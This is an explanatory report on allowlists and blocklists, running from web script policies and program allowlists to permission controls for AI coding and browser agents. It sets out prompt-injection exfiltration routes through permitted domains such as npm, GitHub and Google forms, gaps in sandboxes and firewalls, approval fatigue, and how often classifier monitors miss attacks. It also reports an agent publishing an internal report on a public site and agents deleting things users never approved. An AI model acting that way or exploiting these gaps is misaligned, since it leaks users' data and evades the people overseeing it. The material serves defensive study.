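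These reports don't show how common either kind of refusal is. For deliberate refusals, the nearest measurement is a count of robots.txt files, in which site owners list the automated visitors they don't want. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in August and September 2025, 6.5 percent of the top million websites disallowed the crawler that OpenAI uses to fetch pages at a user's request, and 6.1 percent disallowed Anthropic's equivalent. More sites, 10.6 percent, disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's general crawler, and among the thousand most visited sites the figure for GPTBot was 25.2 percent. If popular sites are also more likely to refuse users' agents, the share of visits affected will be higher than the share of sites. But robots.txt is only a request, and Rijo notes that Google-Agent generally ignores it.

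*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations and found that between 7 and 15 percent of the sites withheld their normal content. Bot detection accounted for 82 percent of these cases, so it blocked roughly 6 to 12 percent of the visits. Blocking depended on which company delivered a site's pages, not on the site's popularity, so one company's default settings can determine whether a great many sites block bots. The researchers used these browsers only to measure the web, and an agent that logs in and buys things may be blocked more often. The study also had no human visitors for comparison, so some of the same sites may block people too.

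Some companies have responded by negotiating access. Meta arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and Shopify opened its network of online stores to AI agents. A site that admits only the agents it has approved has in effect replaced its blocklist with an allowlist. It will refuse a new agent from a small developer, however well the agent behaves, until someone at the site adds it to the list.

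## What studies of allowlists found

Because an allowlist blocks everything that nobody has approved, its compilers don't need to know about new threats. A new phishing page is blocked from the moment it goes up, so there is no detection lag, and hiding the page from crawlers doesn't help the criminal. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) make this case for programs on office computers in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST. Attackers increasingly tailor malicious software to particular victims, so antivirus software may not recognize it, but an allowlist blocks it anyway.

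The argument for allowlists depends on the approved items being safe. Some of the most detailed tests of that assumption come from studies of websites that use allowlists to restrict which scripts can run on their pages.

### Scripts on web pages

Most web pages contain scripts, which are programs that the visitor's browser runs. If a site carelessly copies visitors' text, such as comments, into its pages, an attacker can insert their own script, an attack called cross-site scripting. The browser can't distinguish the attacker's script from the site owner's, so it runs both with the same permissions. The attacker can then read a visitor's private data or act in the visitor's name.

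Content Security Policy lets a site send the browser an allowlist along with each page. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the official specification, gives an example with two rules:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src https://cdn.example.com/scripts/;
                         object-src 'none'
```

The first rule permits scripts only from one folder on one server, and the second forbids plugins such as Flash. An attacker may still insert a script, but the browser won't run it.

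*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined how many policies would stop an attacker. The researchers, who worked at Google, used a Google search index of about 106 billion pages and found policies on 3.9 billion of them. Many sites run the same ready-made software with the same policy (one policy covered more than 600,000 hostnames), so the researchers removed duplicates. That left 26,011 distinct policies, of which 22,425 were in force and meant to limit scripts.

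They then checked the policies automatically for four faults. Three are visible in the policy itself. To find the fourth, they compiled a list of hosts that an attacker could abuse and searched each policy for them. They also examined 2,437 stricter policies that neither permitted every script in the page nor approved every host.

| Fault | All script policies | Strict policies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permits any script written in the page | 87.6% | 0% |
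| Permits scripts from any host | 21.5% | 0% |
| Lists a host that an attacker could abuse | 79.2% | 41.6% |
| Leaves plugins unrestricted | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| At least one of these | 94.7% | 51.0% |

The 94.7 percent is the share of policies that would give no protection once an attacker had found a flaw in the site. It does not measure how many sites were attacked. It is a minimum, because the automatic checks covered only some of the ways around a policy.

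The most common fault was the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which permits every script written directly in the page. Site owners use it because their own pages contain many such scripts and would break without it. Attackers also insert their scripts directly into the page, so the keyword permits those too.

The strict policies are a better test of host lists because their owners had avoided the two crudest mistakes. About four in ten still listed a host that an attacker could abuse. Some hosts deliver data as a script and let the requesting page set part of the script's text, so an attacker can make an approved host return the attacker's own instructions. Others store a copy of AngularJS, a programming library that finds instructions in a page's text and runs them. An attacker who can insert text into the page can load the library from the approved host and use it to run instructions in that text.

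Neither feature endangers the host itself, so the host's owner has no reason to remove it. The owner may not know that other sites have listed the host. The researchers found a way to abuse 14 of the 15 most commonly listed hosts, although two of the 14 could be abused only if the policy also had another weak setting. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google.

Removing the risky features from the ten worst hosts would barely have helped. Those hosts were enough to defeat 68 percent of all the policies, but an attacker could still have defeated 66 percent through other hosts. The number of hosts a policy listed mattered more. The researchers could get around 94.8 percent of policies that listed 12 hosts, the median number, but they judged very short lists "still quite safe".

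### Lists that go out of date

An entry can also become dangerous after someone approves it. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive's records to follow the policies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 373 sites that listed particular domains for scripts, 50 had approved at least one that an attacker could have exploited. Some of these domains had expired or had no owner, so anyone could have bought them and sent scripts from them. The restaurant guide Zomato listed an expired domain for 39 days. Others were typing errors, including one that the credit bureau Experian listed for seven months.

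The case for allowlists leaves out this kind of delay. An allowlist blocks new threats immediately, but approved items that turn dangerous stay allowed until someone removes them, and nobody may be watching for them.

Owners also struggled to keep their lists complete. Airbnb began testing a policy in November 2014 with 17 approved sites. The list had grown to 21 by the following March, when the company replaced it with an entry that approved any site with an encrypted connection. Airbnb kept that entry through 222 policy changes between May 2015 and December 2017, and did not settle on a limited list until March 2018. Of 449 sites that tried out a script policy in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything, only 130 went on to enforce one.

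Much of the work of maintaining an allowlist comes from code that other companies supply, such as advertisements. *Overview of our upcoming NDSS 2021 paper "Who's Hosting the Block Party?"* (2021), by the Secure Web Applications Group, describes a 12-week study of 8,041 leading sites. Outside companies' scripts kept loading more scripts from new hosts, and those hosts accounted for more than half of the additions the sites' allowlists would have needed. To keep their lists as short as possible, 74 percent of the sites would also have had to remove hosts that the outside companies no longer used.

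### Approving individual scripts

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that sites should approve individual scripts instead of listing hosts. The server generates a new random code for each response, puts it in the policy and attaches it to every script that belongs on the page. The browser runs only scripts that carry the code, which an attacker can't predict. Approved scripts often load others that lack the code, so the researchers also proposed a keyword, `strict-dynamic`, that extends approval to those scripts.

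Google had already tried replacing a host list with one-time codes on Google Maps Activities, a service with four million monthly users. Its developers made five major changes to the list during 2015, and by the end it had 15 long entries, at least one of which an attacker could abuse. After the switch, the policy needed no further changes up to the time of the study. The safer policy was also easier to maintain, which is encouraging, but this is a single case reported by the people who proposed the method.

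One-time codes have become more common since then. Fewer than 1 percent of the script policies in the 2016 study used them, compared with about 20 percent in the 2025 edition of the Web Almanac's *Security* chapter, part of an annual survey of how people build websites. The survey also found `unsafe-inline` in 92 percent of script policies. That figure exaggerates the problem because browsers ignore the keyword when a one-time code is present, but at least 72 percent of the policies must have had the keyword and no code to cancel it. Few sites have adopted `strict-dynamic`. The survey found it in about 10 percent of script policies, and Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, a June 2026 count by a company that sells policy monitoring, found it in 1.6 percent of policies of every kind.

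Some sites also use the codes wrongly. Golinelli, Bonomi and Crispo (2023), in *The Nonce-nce of Web Security*, requested pages twice from popular sites and compared the codes. Of the 2,271 sites that used codes, 598 (26 percent) sent the same one more than once, which may let an attacker learn it in advance and attach it to a malicious script. Some of the 598 weren't vulnerable because the repeated code came from a cache, which stores a page and sends the same copy to later visitors, and an attacker can't insert anything into that copy.

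### Programs on company computers

Organizations also use allowlists to control which programs their computers may run. The choice of matching key largely determines how safe such a list is and how much work it takes, as the handbook by Sedgewick and colleagues explains:

| Key | What can go wrong | When the entry needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| File name | An attacker gives a malicious file an approved name | Rarely |
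| Folder | Any file that an attacker puts in the folder will run | Rarely |
| Publisher | The entry covers all the publisher's programs, including old versions with known flaws | When the publisher changes its signing key |
| File fingerprint | The entry refuses a legitimate new version | After every update |

Sedgewick and colleagues recommend identifying programs by both publisher and fingerprint, but warn that this can take a lot of work. After each security update, someone has to add the new fingerprint, or the updated program may not run, and remove the old one, or the flawed version stays approved. Many products reduce this work by letting trusted update software add entries automatically. Even so, Sedgewick and colleagues tell organizations to expect to need dedicated staff, and they consider program allowlists generally impractical for homes and small offices. Allowlists are easiest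 to use on a machine with a narrow job, such as a public terminal that runs only a web browser.

The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also advises on computer security, calls program allowlists one of the most effective protections available. Its *Australian Government Top Four Mitigation* estimates that four measures together, including program allowlists and prompt software updates, would have countered at least 85 percent of the intrusions the agency dealt with in 2011. The estimate does not separate the effect of allowlists from that of the other three measures, and it is a judgment about what would have happened rather than a comparison between organizations with and without the measures.

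The agency's own guidance describes a serious gap in most program allowlists, which approve Microsoft's programs by default. Attackers who get into a computer can use some of these programs, a practice known as "living off the land". The agency therefore tells organizations to add Microsoft's blocklist of programs that attackers misuse. For these programs, protection again depends on someone discovering the danger and listing it, which is the weakness that an allowlist was supposed to remove.

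In November 2023, the agency added this blocklist and a yearly review of the rules to the standard that most Australian government departments have to meet. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), its report to parliament, shows that fewer government bodies met the standard for program allowlists in 2025 than in 2023. The agency attributes the fall to the stricter requirements, so it doesn't mean that computers became less secure. It suggests that many bodies had an allowlist without the blocklist or the yearly review.

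The 2025 share was still at least 46 percent. The report puts seven of the agency's eight recommended measures at or above that level. The exception was multi-factor login, at 34 percent, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. These figures come mainly from a survey in which government bodies assessed themselves, and they measure whether the bodies had adopted the controls, not how many attacks the controls stopped.

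### Popular sites and the pages they host

Blocklist operators can avoid embarrassing mistakes by exempting popular websites, most easily by copying a published popularity ranking. The ranking then works as an allowlist, although its compilers never checked whether the sites were safe.

Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018), in *Tranco*, compared four such rankings with Google's blocklist on a single day in May 2018.

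| Ranking | Main basis | Domains on Google's blocklist |
|---|---|---:|
| Alexa | Visits reported by users' browsers | 547 |
| Cisco Umbrella | DNS lookups | 1,011 |
| Majestic | Links from other sites | 2,162 |
| Quantcast | Visitors in the United States | 224 |

The 2,162 harmful domains on Majestic's list were only 0.22 percent of its million entries. But Quad9, one of the protective DNS services, exempted every domain on the list from blocking, so its users could have reached any of the 2,162. Google's blocklist misses some harmful domains, so the rankings probably contained more than these counts show.

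A domain can even become popular because it is harmful. If malicious software on thousands of computers keeps contacting the same domain, that domain will rise in a ranking based on lookups. Criminals can also push a site up a ranking deliberately. Alexa's data came from perhaps a million people's browsers at most, and a single web request was enough to get a site into its top million. Le Pochat and colleagues easily reached rank 28,798. Reaching a given rank in their own ranking, Tranco, takes at least four times as much effort, but a high rank still doesn't show whether a site is safe.

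Hosting services raise a different problem, because their popularity is genuine. Cisco's ranking adds the traffic of every site under a domain to the domain's own total, so a free website builder with a million small customers ranks high. An allowlist entry for the builder's domain approves all of its customers' pages, including new phishing pages.

Criminals use web-hosting services so heavily that an allowlist approving all those in Lee and colleagues' takedown analysis would have stopped at most 55 percent of the phishing domains, even if every other entry was safe. Google's blocklist also missed most of the phishing pages that Saha Roy and colleagues found on free website builders, so a system that combined an allowlist with a blocklist could still let those pages through.

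### Approving a place does not approve a use

Most of these failures happen because an entry approves a place, such as a host, a folder or a domain, while safety depends on who uses it and what they do there. A site owner who lists a host for its visitor statistics also approves everything else on it, including pages that strangers can put there. If the domain expires, the entry still applies to whoever buys it.

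Narrower entries solve part of this problem. Approving programs by file fingerprint blocks a malicious program even in an approved folder, and requiring scripts to carry a one-time code blocks a stranger's script even on an approved host. An allowlist could likewise approve one customer's site on a website builder and block all the others.

A narrower list refuses more legitimate work. The Secure Web Applications Group's study measured this for scripts. Only 1,894 of the 8,041 sites, or 23.5 percent, could have adopted `strict-dynamic` without breaking something that outside companies supplied. The other owners would have had to drop a supplier, persuade it to rewrite its code or accept that part of the site would stop working. Similarly, when a list identifies programs by fingerprint, an urgent security update won't run until someone approves its fingerprint. For sites made with website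 builders, a narrower list would block small businesses and clubs whose sites nobody has reviewed.

Narrower entries also do little to prevent the misuse of an approved item. When an attacker uses one of Microsoft's programs, the fingerprint matches because the file is genuine. A script with a valid one-time code can still be dangerous if it carries out instructions it finds in a visitor's comment. To prevent such misuse, a list would have to describe permitted uses as well as items, and there are far more uses than items.

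The coding agent in the opening example shows how hard that can be. If the planted command had posted the programmer's note as a comment on GitHub instead of sending it to httpbin.org, a list that checked only domains would have permitted it. A rule that let the agent read GitHub but not post there would stop the leak, but also stop the agent from submitting its fix. Allowing posts only to the project with the bug would let the agent finish the job, but if the project were public, the attacker could read the note there.

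## How deployed agents are restricted and what their users approve

Companies set different defaults for their AI agents. OpenAI's Codex starts with no network access, GitHub's coding agent starts with an allowlist, and Anthropic's Claude Code now starts with a second model that checks most actions before they run. The settings in the table come from Anthropic, GitHub, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and its guide to Codex in the cloud, and NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs*. Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's browser agent. OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.

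| Agent and date of settings | Default | Matching key | Where the check runs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer, June 2026 | No network access without approval | Domain; start of a command | Operating system, plus an optional proxy | User, within an administrator's limits |
| Codex in the cloud, May 2026 | No internet access once the agent starts work | Domain; request type | OpenAI's servers | Whoever sets up the environment |
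| Claude Code, November 2026 | A second model reviews most actions; sandbox off | Tool, command text, file path or domain | Claude Code; operating system and proxy if the sandbox is on | User, project or administrator |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent, August 2026 | Firewall on, with an allowlist of software sources | Domain, or web address with path | Firewall around the agent's commands | Organization and repository administrators |
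| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Some categories of site blocked; Claude screens its own actions | Site; type of action | Browser extension | User, within an organization's lists |
| OpenShell, March 2026 | All connections refused | Host, port, program, request type and path | Proxy | Whoever writes the policy |

When network access is off, the planted command in the GitHub example fails whatever address it contains. Codex has to ask the user before running anything that needs the network, and a user who tires of these requests can turn network access on. Doing so opens every address unless the user also turns on the proxy that applies domain rules, which is a separate setting and is off by default. Once the proxy is running, it refuses every domain until the user lists some.

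In the cloud, Codex has internet access while setup scripts install software but loses it before the agent starts work. OpenAI also removes the task's stored secrets, such as passwords, at that point, so the agent no longer has them to leak if the user later permits a few domains.

### Routes that the lists do not cover

Claude Code's sandbox also has a domain allowlist, which starts empty, but the user has to turn the sandbox on. It covers shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic points out that the tools for reading files and web pages run outside it. So do MCP servers, the add-on programs that give an agent more tools. GitHub's firewall similarly covers programs that the agent starts through its command tool but not MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. An administrator who sees that the firewall is on could easily assume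 that it covers everything the agent does.

Two of Claude Code's defaults also prioritize finishing the task over enforcing the list. If the sandbox can't start, for example because of a missing component, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and if a rule already permits the command, it can do so without asking the user. Users and administrators can turn off both behaviors.

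Some agents handle refusals better than the protective DNS services that report blocked sites as nonexistent. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Someone can then add a missing entry to the allowlist, or notice that the agent tried to contact a strange server.

Who can add entries to a list matters as much as what is on it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that, since April 2026, an organization's administrators can set one policy for all its repositories and stop the people who run each repository from adding entries. By default, the people who run each repository still set its policy. Claude Code merges the lists in different settings files, so a developer can widen the company's allowlist unless an administrator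 has locked it. The agent itself must not be able to widen the list, because an agent that could edit its own settings files could grant itself permission for anything. Both Codex and Claude Code therefore prevent sandboxed commands from changing those files.

Developers also write blocklists of commands to protect their files. Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 published lists in *One Goal, Many Commands* and found that, depending on the file operation, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists meant to block it did so only partly. An operating system's sandbox is a firmer barrier because it refuses access to the file or the network while the program runs, however the agent worded the command.

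Claude in Chrome relies more on blocklists than the coding agents do, since a person may ask a browser agent to visit almost any site. It refuses to open adult sites and known piracy sites, and it asks before opening financial ones. Anthropic thinks these lists probably miss some sites and asks users to report them. The user can approve a site permanently, but some limits depend on the type of action and still apply there. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information on an approved site, and it may not make purchases on any site.

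OpenShell combines more keys in one rule than any of the others. A policy could let one program fetch pages from one folder of a server but not post there, and block every other program from reaching the server. The proxy checks the destination and the program that opened the connection. For web services, it can also decrypt the traffic and compare each request's type and path with the policy. Someone has to write these rules in advance, and a program that starts using a new path will stop working until they update the policy. NVIDIA makes the work easier by logging the reason for each refusal and letting administrators change the policy while the agent runs.

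### Permitted domains that accept private data

OpenAI's ready-made allowlist includes github.com, npmjs.com, google.com and azure.com. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, explains how an attacker could collect stolen data through sites like these. Anyone with a free account can publish on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, so planted instructions could make the agent publish private files there as a package. They could also make it put the files in a public GitHub repository. An attacker can also create a form on Google's document service and have the agent submit data to it.

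Wildcard entries for cloud services have the same weakness as entries for website builders, because they cover every customer's content. If a developer permits every address ending in amazonaws.com so that the agent can reach one storage folder, the entry also covers any folder an attacker rents there.

OpenAI lets users restrict Codex in the cloud to the request types that normally fetch information. This restriction would have stopped the command in the GitHub example, which used a request type meant for sending data. But a request to fetch a page can also carry data in its address, as in PromptArmor's example with Google's forms.

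An agent can leak data to a permitted site even when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to finish the task by publishing the report on a public code-sharing site. A list that permitted the site would not have stopped the leak. The second model, which also looks at what the agent is sending, blocked it.

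The makers give similar advice on choosing entries. OpenAI recommends permitting only the domains and request types that the task needs, and it acknowledges that finding the right ones might take some trial and error. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic advises organizations to start with a restrictive allowlist and widen it as they gain experience. PromptArmor suggests questions to ask about each candidate:

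- Can a stranger get their own address under the domain?
- Does the service accept data sent with somebody else's access key?
- Can a stranger create a place on the site where the agent could submit something?
- Does an unknown person or company control the domain?

GitHub and npm fail this test, but developers allowlist them anyway because a coding agent is of little use without them. Docker's *Policies*, documentation for a sandbox that can run agents, includes github.com in a sample rule for downloading packages. Just below the sample, it warns that allowing a broad domain like github.com gives access to whatever people have uploaded there.

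Copying a list from one product to another can also widen it. In GitHub's firewall, an entry for a domain covers all its subdomains. The same entry in Claude Code, or in Codex on a user's computer, covers only the exact name. A company that moves its Codex list to GitHub's agent would permit hosts that nobody had reviewed.

Some newer controls tie a permission to a particular use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one in Claude Code's web version, where the agent sends code to GitHub through a relay. The relay adds the real GitHub credential only after checking, among other things, that the code is going to the branch chosen for the task. An agent under an attacker's influence could not use that credential to send the code to the attacker's repository. If the chosen repository is public, though, the attacker can still read the code there.

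Claude Code's sandbox can protect passwords and access keys in a similar way. A command receives a placeholder instead of the real value, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to hosts approved for that secret. Any other host receives only the placeholder. This protects only the secrets that someone has listed, not the rest of the user's files.

Permissions can also expire with the task, which avoids the stale entries that troubled website owners. When a user of Claude in Chrome chooses to approve actions manually, Claude first writes a plan that names the sites it will use, and the approved plan serves as an allowlist for that task. Claude Code can limit permissions to a single command when the sandbox and the second model are both on. The agent names the hosts that the command needs, the second model reviews them together with the command, and the permission ends when the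 command does. But in both products the agent proposes the entries, and it may already be following planted instructions, so the protection depends on the user or model that reviews them.

### How often people ignore browser warnings

In the three-way gate, an action on neither list goes to the user, so the protection depends on how carefully people answer. Browsers had been putting a similar question to people for years before AI agents existed. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Chrome and Firefox on more than 25 million warnings to measure how often people proceeded anyway:

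| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People mostly obeyed malware and phishing warnings, which appeared when a site was on a blocklist, but they ignored certificate warnings much more often. An expired or incorrectly set up certificate can cause a warning, so many certificate warnings concern harmless sites, and experienced users may have learned this.

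Chrome's users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's. The design of the warnings probably contributed to this gap, which accuracy can't explain. Firefox required more clicks to proceed, and it remembered exceptions, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings about sites they had already accepted. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) found that many more people heeded the new warning, but its wording failed to make the danger well understood, which was the redesign's other aim.

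Claude Code's users approve permission prompts far more often than browser users proceed past security warnings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from about March 2026, gives an approval rate of 93 percent. By August 2026, Anthropic reported 97 percent.

The comparison makes agent users look more careless than they are. A browser warns about a site when it detects a problem or finds the site on a blocklist, whereas Claude Code's manual mode requests approval for most commands that no rule covers, including routine test runs. The closest parallel in the browser data is Chrome's certificate warning, which was often a false alarm and which most people dismissed.

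Browser warnings and agent permission prompts also encourage different choices. Browser warnings usually make leaving the easiest option. In Anthropic's example of a Claude Code prompt, three of the four options begin with "Yes": approve once, approve and stop asking about such commands, or approve and let the second model decide from now on.

### What a high approval rate means

Chen and Lin take the 93 percent figure as a sign that users approve requests without thinking, which would make the list of actions that need approval another allowlist. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from the 97 percent figure, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If nearly all requests were harmless, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

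The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully users review requests, because it would barely change if they became much more careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One user rejects 30 requests, including one dangerous one, and rejects the other 29 for reasons such as the agent taking a clumsy approach. A second user rejects the same 29 and all ten dangerous requests, for a total of 39. Their approval rates are 97.0 and 96.1 percent, although the first user approved nine dangerous requests and the second approved none.

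Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which shows that they are willing to say no to the agent. This isn't evidence that they neglect smaller requests, because people reject a plan when they want something done differently, and a command to run the tests, for example, gives them little to disagree with.

A better test is to show people a dangerous request and see whether they notice. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would have run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused.

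The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk. Some may have noticed the danger and not cared, and people protecting their own work would probably do better. Anthropic also had a reason to want people to do badly, because it published the result in the article announcing that a model would replace most approval requests.

Even so, inattention probably contributed a good deal to the result. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests. A lack of concern about a test environment would explain a low refusal rate throughout, but not this fall. The people who answered the most requests may have differed from the others, but fatigue is the more obvious explanation.

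Users also write rules that let agents act without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 percent permit any shell command, and that another 43 percent permit programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has in effect permitted everything. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about half have. Airbnb did much the same with its list of script hosts.

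A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all approval requests. Users in this mode never see most of the requests they might have rejected, so the approval rate describes only users who still answer them. Those users may be more careful than average, or they may never have changed the settings.

### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's earlier article describes the sandbox as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network break the isolation. Skipping all requests takes no work but gives no protection. As a compromise, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, answers requests in the user's place. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and by November it was the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and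 the VS Code editor on every plan.

Claude Code's auto mode still uses allowlists and blocklists. It first applies the user's own rules, ignoring any broad enough to permit almost any command. With a few exceptions, it then permits read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. Most remaining actions go to the classifier, which has a list of forbidden kinds of action, a list of exceptions and a description of what the user trusts. Initially, that description covers only the project folder and the repositories connected to it when the session began. If the agent connects a new repository later, the classifier treats it as untrusted.

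These lists are written in ordinary language, and the classifier judges an action by what it would do instead of matching its text against a pattern, so rewording a command is less likely to defeat it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages. This prevents instructions planted in a page from reaching the classifier directly, and it prevents the agent from talking the classifier into allowing an action.

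The first version worked in two stages. A quick check marked each action as acceptable or suspicious, with instructions to block when in doubt. The model then thought more carefully about the suspicious actions and released those it judged harmless. Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| Test | Actions tested | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked, real work by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
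| Dangerous actions missed, real cases | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, invented cases | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage stopped, so it reduces wrong blocks but lets more harmful actions through. With both stages, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked about twice. A wrong block is less disruptive for an agent than in a browser, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task.

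The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In these cases the agent had gone further than the user wanted without anyone attacking it, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who were skipping the approval requests, but arguably worse for anyone who reads each one carefully.

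Few people seem to read approval requests that carefully. In the study with paid testers, a later version of the classifier blocked 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to 89.6 percent, but users would have had to deal with all the interruptions.

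Anthropic also compared the two approaches in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

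Deliberate attacks are a harder test for the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. The share of attacks it missed then fell from 12 to 7 percent, on a set that included attacks Anthropic had already seen. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it also missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were few successful attacks left for the classifier to stop.

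Codex has a similar reviewer, but approval requests go to the user by default. The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as a request to an unlisted domain. It refuses any action it rates as a critical risk and permits high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. OpenAI turns the reviewer on in the sample configuration it published from its own use of Codex.

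Auto mode still leaves some decisions to people. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A request that comes after so many blocks is more likely to be dangerous than a routine request to run the tests. It could also be another false alarm, since repeated blocks often mean that nobody has configured the classifier with the servers and repositories the company trusts. The user has to decide which it is, with less recent practice at answering such requests than they had in manual mode.

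## Tests of agents working under lists

To test a list, researchers give an agent ordinary tasks, place hostile text in some of the material it reads, and run the tasks with and without the list. They count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted and how often it completes the user's task. The second count matters because a list could prevent every attack by blocking everything the agent tries to do.

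Several studies use AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks in simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill when an attacker has planted instructions to send money elsewhere. An attack can fail because the model ignores the instructions or because the list blocks the action, so measuring the list's effect requires a comparison with the runs without a list.

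### An allowlist in the prompt

A developer can write an allowlist into the model's instructions or have separate software enforce it. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared the two methods on 200 tasks. Each agent had permission for one kind of work, such as analytics, but the task called for a tool from another, such as payments. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. In the prompt version, the model saw all the tools, and its instructions named the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the software version, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw them.

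| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no list | Allowlist in the prompt | Allowlist in the proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't select a tool it isn't shown, and the proxy would refuse the call if the model produced the tool's name anyway.

The other figures are probably too high to represent the actual danger, because Uppala required the models to call a tool every time, even if they would otherwise have declined. In a separate test, the models could decline, and they received 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the prompt restricting its tool use, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99 of them. Llama called no tool for only 13, although some of its calls may have been to permitted tools that could not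 satisfy the request.

### A tool that is only sometimes dangerous

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed allowlist on agents that help run a computer network. The agent reads a ticket, log or chat message and picks one of six simulated tools, the most dangerous of which changes the network's configuration. Of the 130 scenarios, 80 contain an attack. Half of these attacks are blunt orders to ignore the rules, and the other half imitate messages such as a manager's approval or an emergency order. Another ten scenarios contain genuinely approved changes. Every scenario was run on three small models, for a total of 240 attack runs and 30 runs with approved changes.

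| Protection | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions under attack | Useful actions on approved changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 82.5% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 72.7% | 100% |
| Second model call to judge the action | 10.0% | 84.6% | not tested |
| Fixed allowlist | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |

The fixed allowlist removes the configuration tool in every context. It stopped most of the attacks, and the 12 unsafe actions that remained were probably requests for the network's internal layout, which a permitted tool could reveal. But the list also blocked all 30 approved changes. That wouldn't matter to an organization whose agent only diagnoses faults, but one that wants its agent to fix them would have to drop the list or make the fixes itself.

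The last method looks up each proposed change in the organization's approval records. It permits the change only if a record names the same tool, device and change and the approved time window is open, so an approval that an attacker writes into a ticket has no effect. The method blocked every attack, but this was almost guaranteed because none of the attacks had a matching record and the attackers could not alter the records. The result for approved changes is more informative, since it shows that the check did not simply block everything.

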